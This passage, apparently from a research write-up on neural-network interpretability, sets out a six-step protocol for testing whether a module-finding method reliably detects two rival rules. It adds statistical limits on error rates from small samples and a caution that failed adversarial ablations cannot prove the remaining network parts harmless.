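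1. Build networks that contain rival rules. Training on two cues that always agree is not enough, since a network may learn only one. Researchers could instead train two single-rule networks, add their scores, and continue training the combined network so that the rules can come to share weights. Labelled probes would confirm that both rules survived.
2. Build control networks with a single rule, varying the learning rate and other training settings. Some controls should contain two copies of the rule, and others should detect the rival cue without using it.
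3. Give the analyst the weights, the training data and unlabelled inputs, but not the labelled probes or the number of rules. The analyst fixes all thresholds in advance, and someone else uses the hidden labels only to score the results.
4. Ask the analyst to predict how the network will answer new inputs after each reported module is removed. Score separately the inputs on which the rules disagree, because on the others the analyst could do well by repeating the network's original answers.
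5. Repeat the test with different random seeds, both for training the networks and for running the method. Compare modules by their behaviour, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can compute the same thing.
6. Measure how much the parts outside the reported modules can affect the output, on the new inputs as well as on the training data.

Testing only a few networks can't rule out a high error rate. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in six controls. The same calculation applies to the six transformers in which Makou and colleagues detected both rules, so that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. With 60 networks and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

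The last step needs a bound on how much the rest of the network can change the score, since training accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose the reported modules give a score of 5 on training pictures and −1 when the cues conflict, and the rest of the network can shift the score by up to 1.5 in either direction. That shift could not change any training answer, but it could reverse the answer when the cues conflict.

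Adversarial ablation can estimate this limit by searching for the most damaging combination of removals, but the search may miss that combination. A failed attack therefore cannot prove that the remaining parts are harmless, and even a successful search covers only the inputs the researchers tried.
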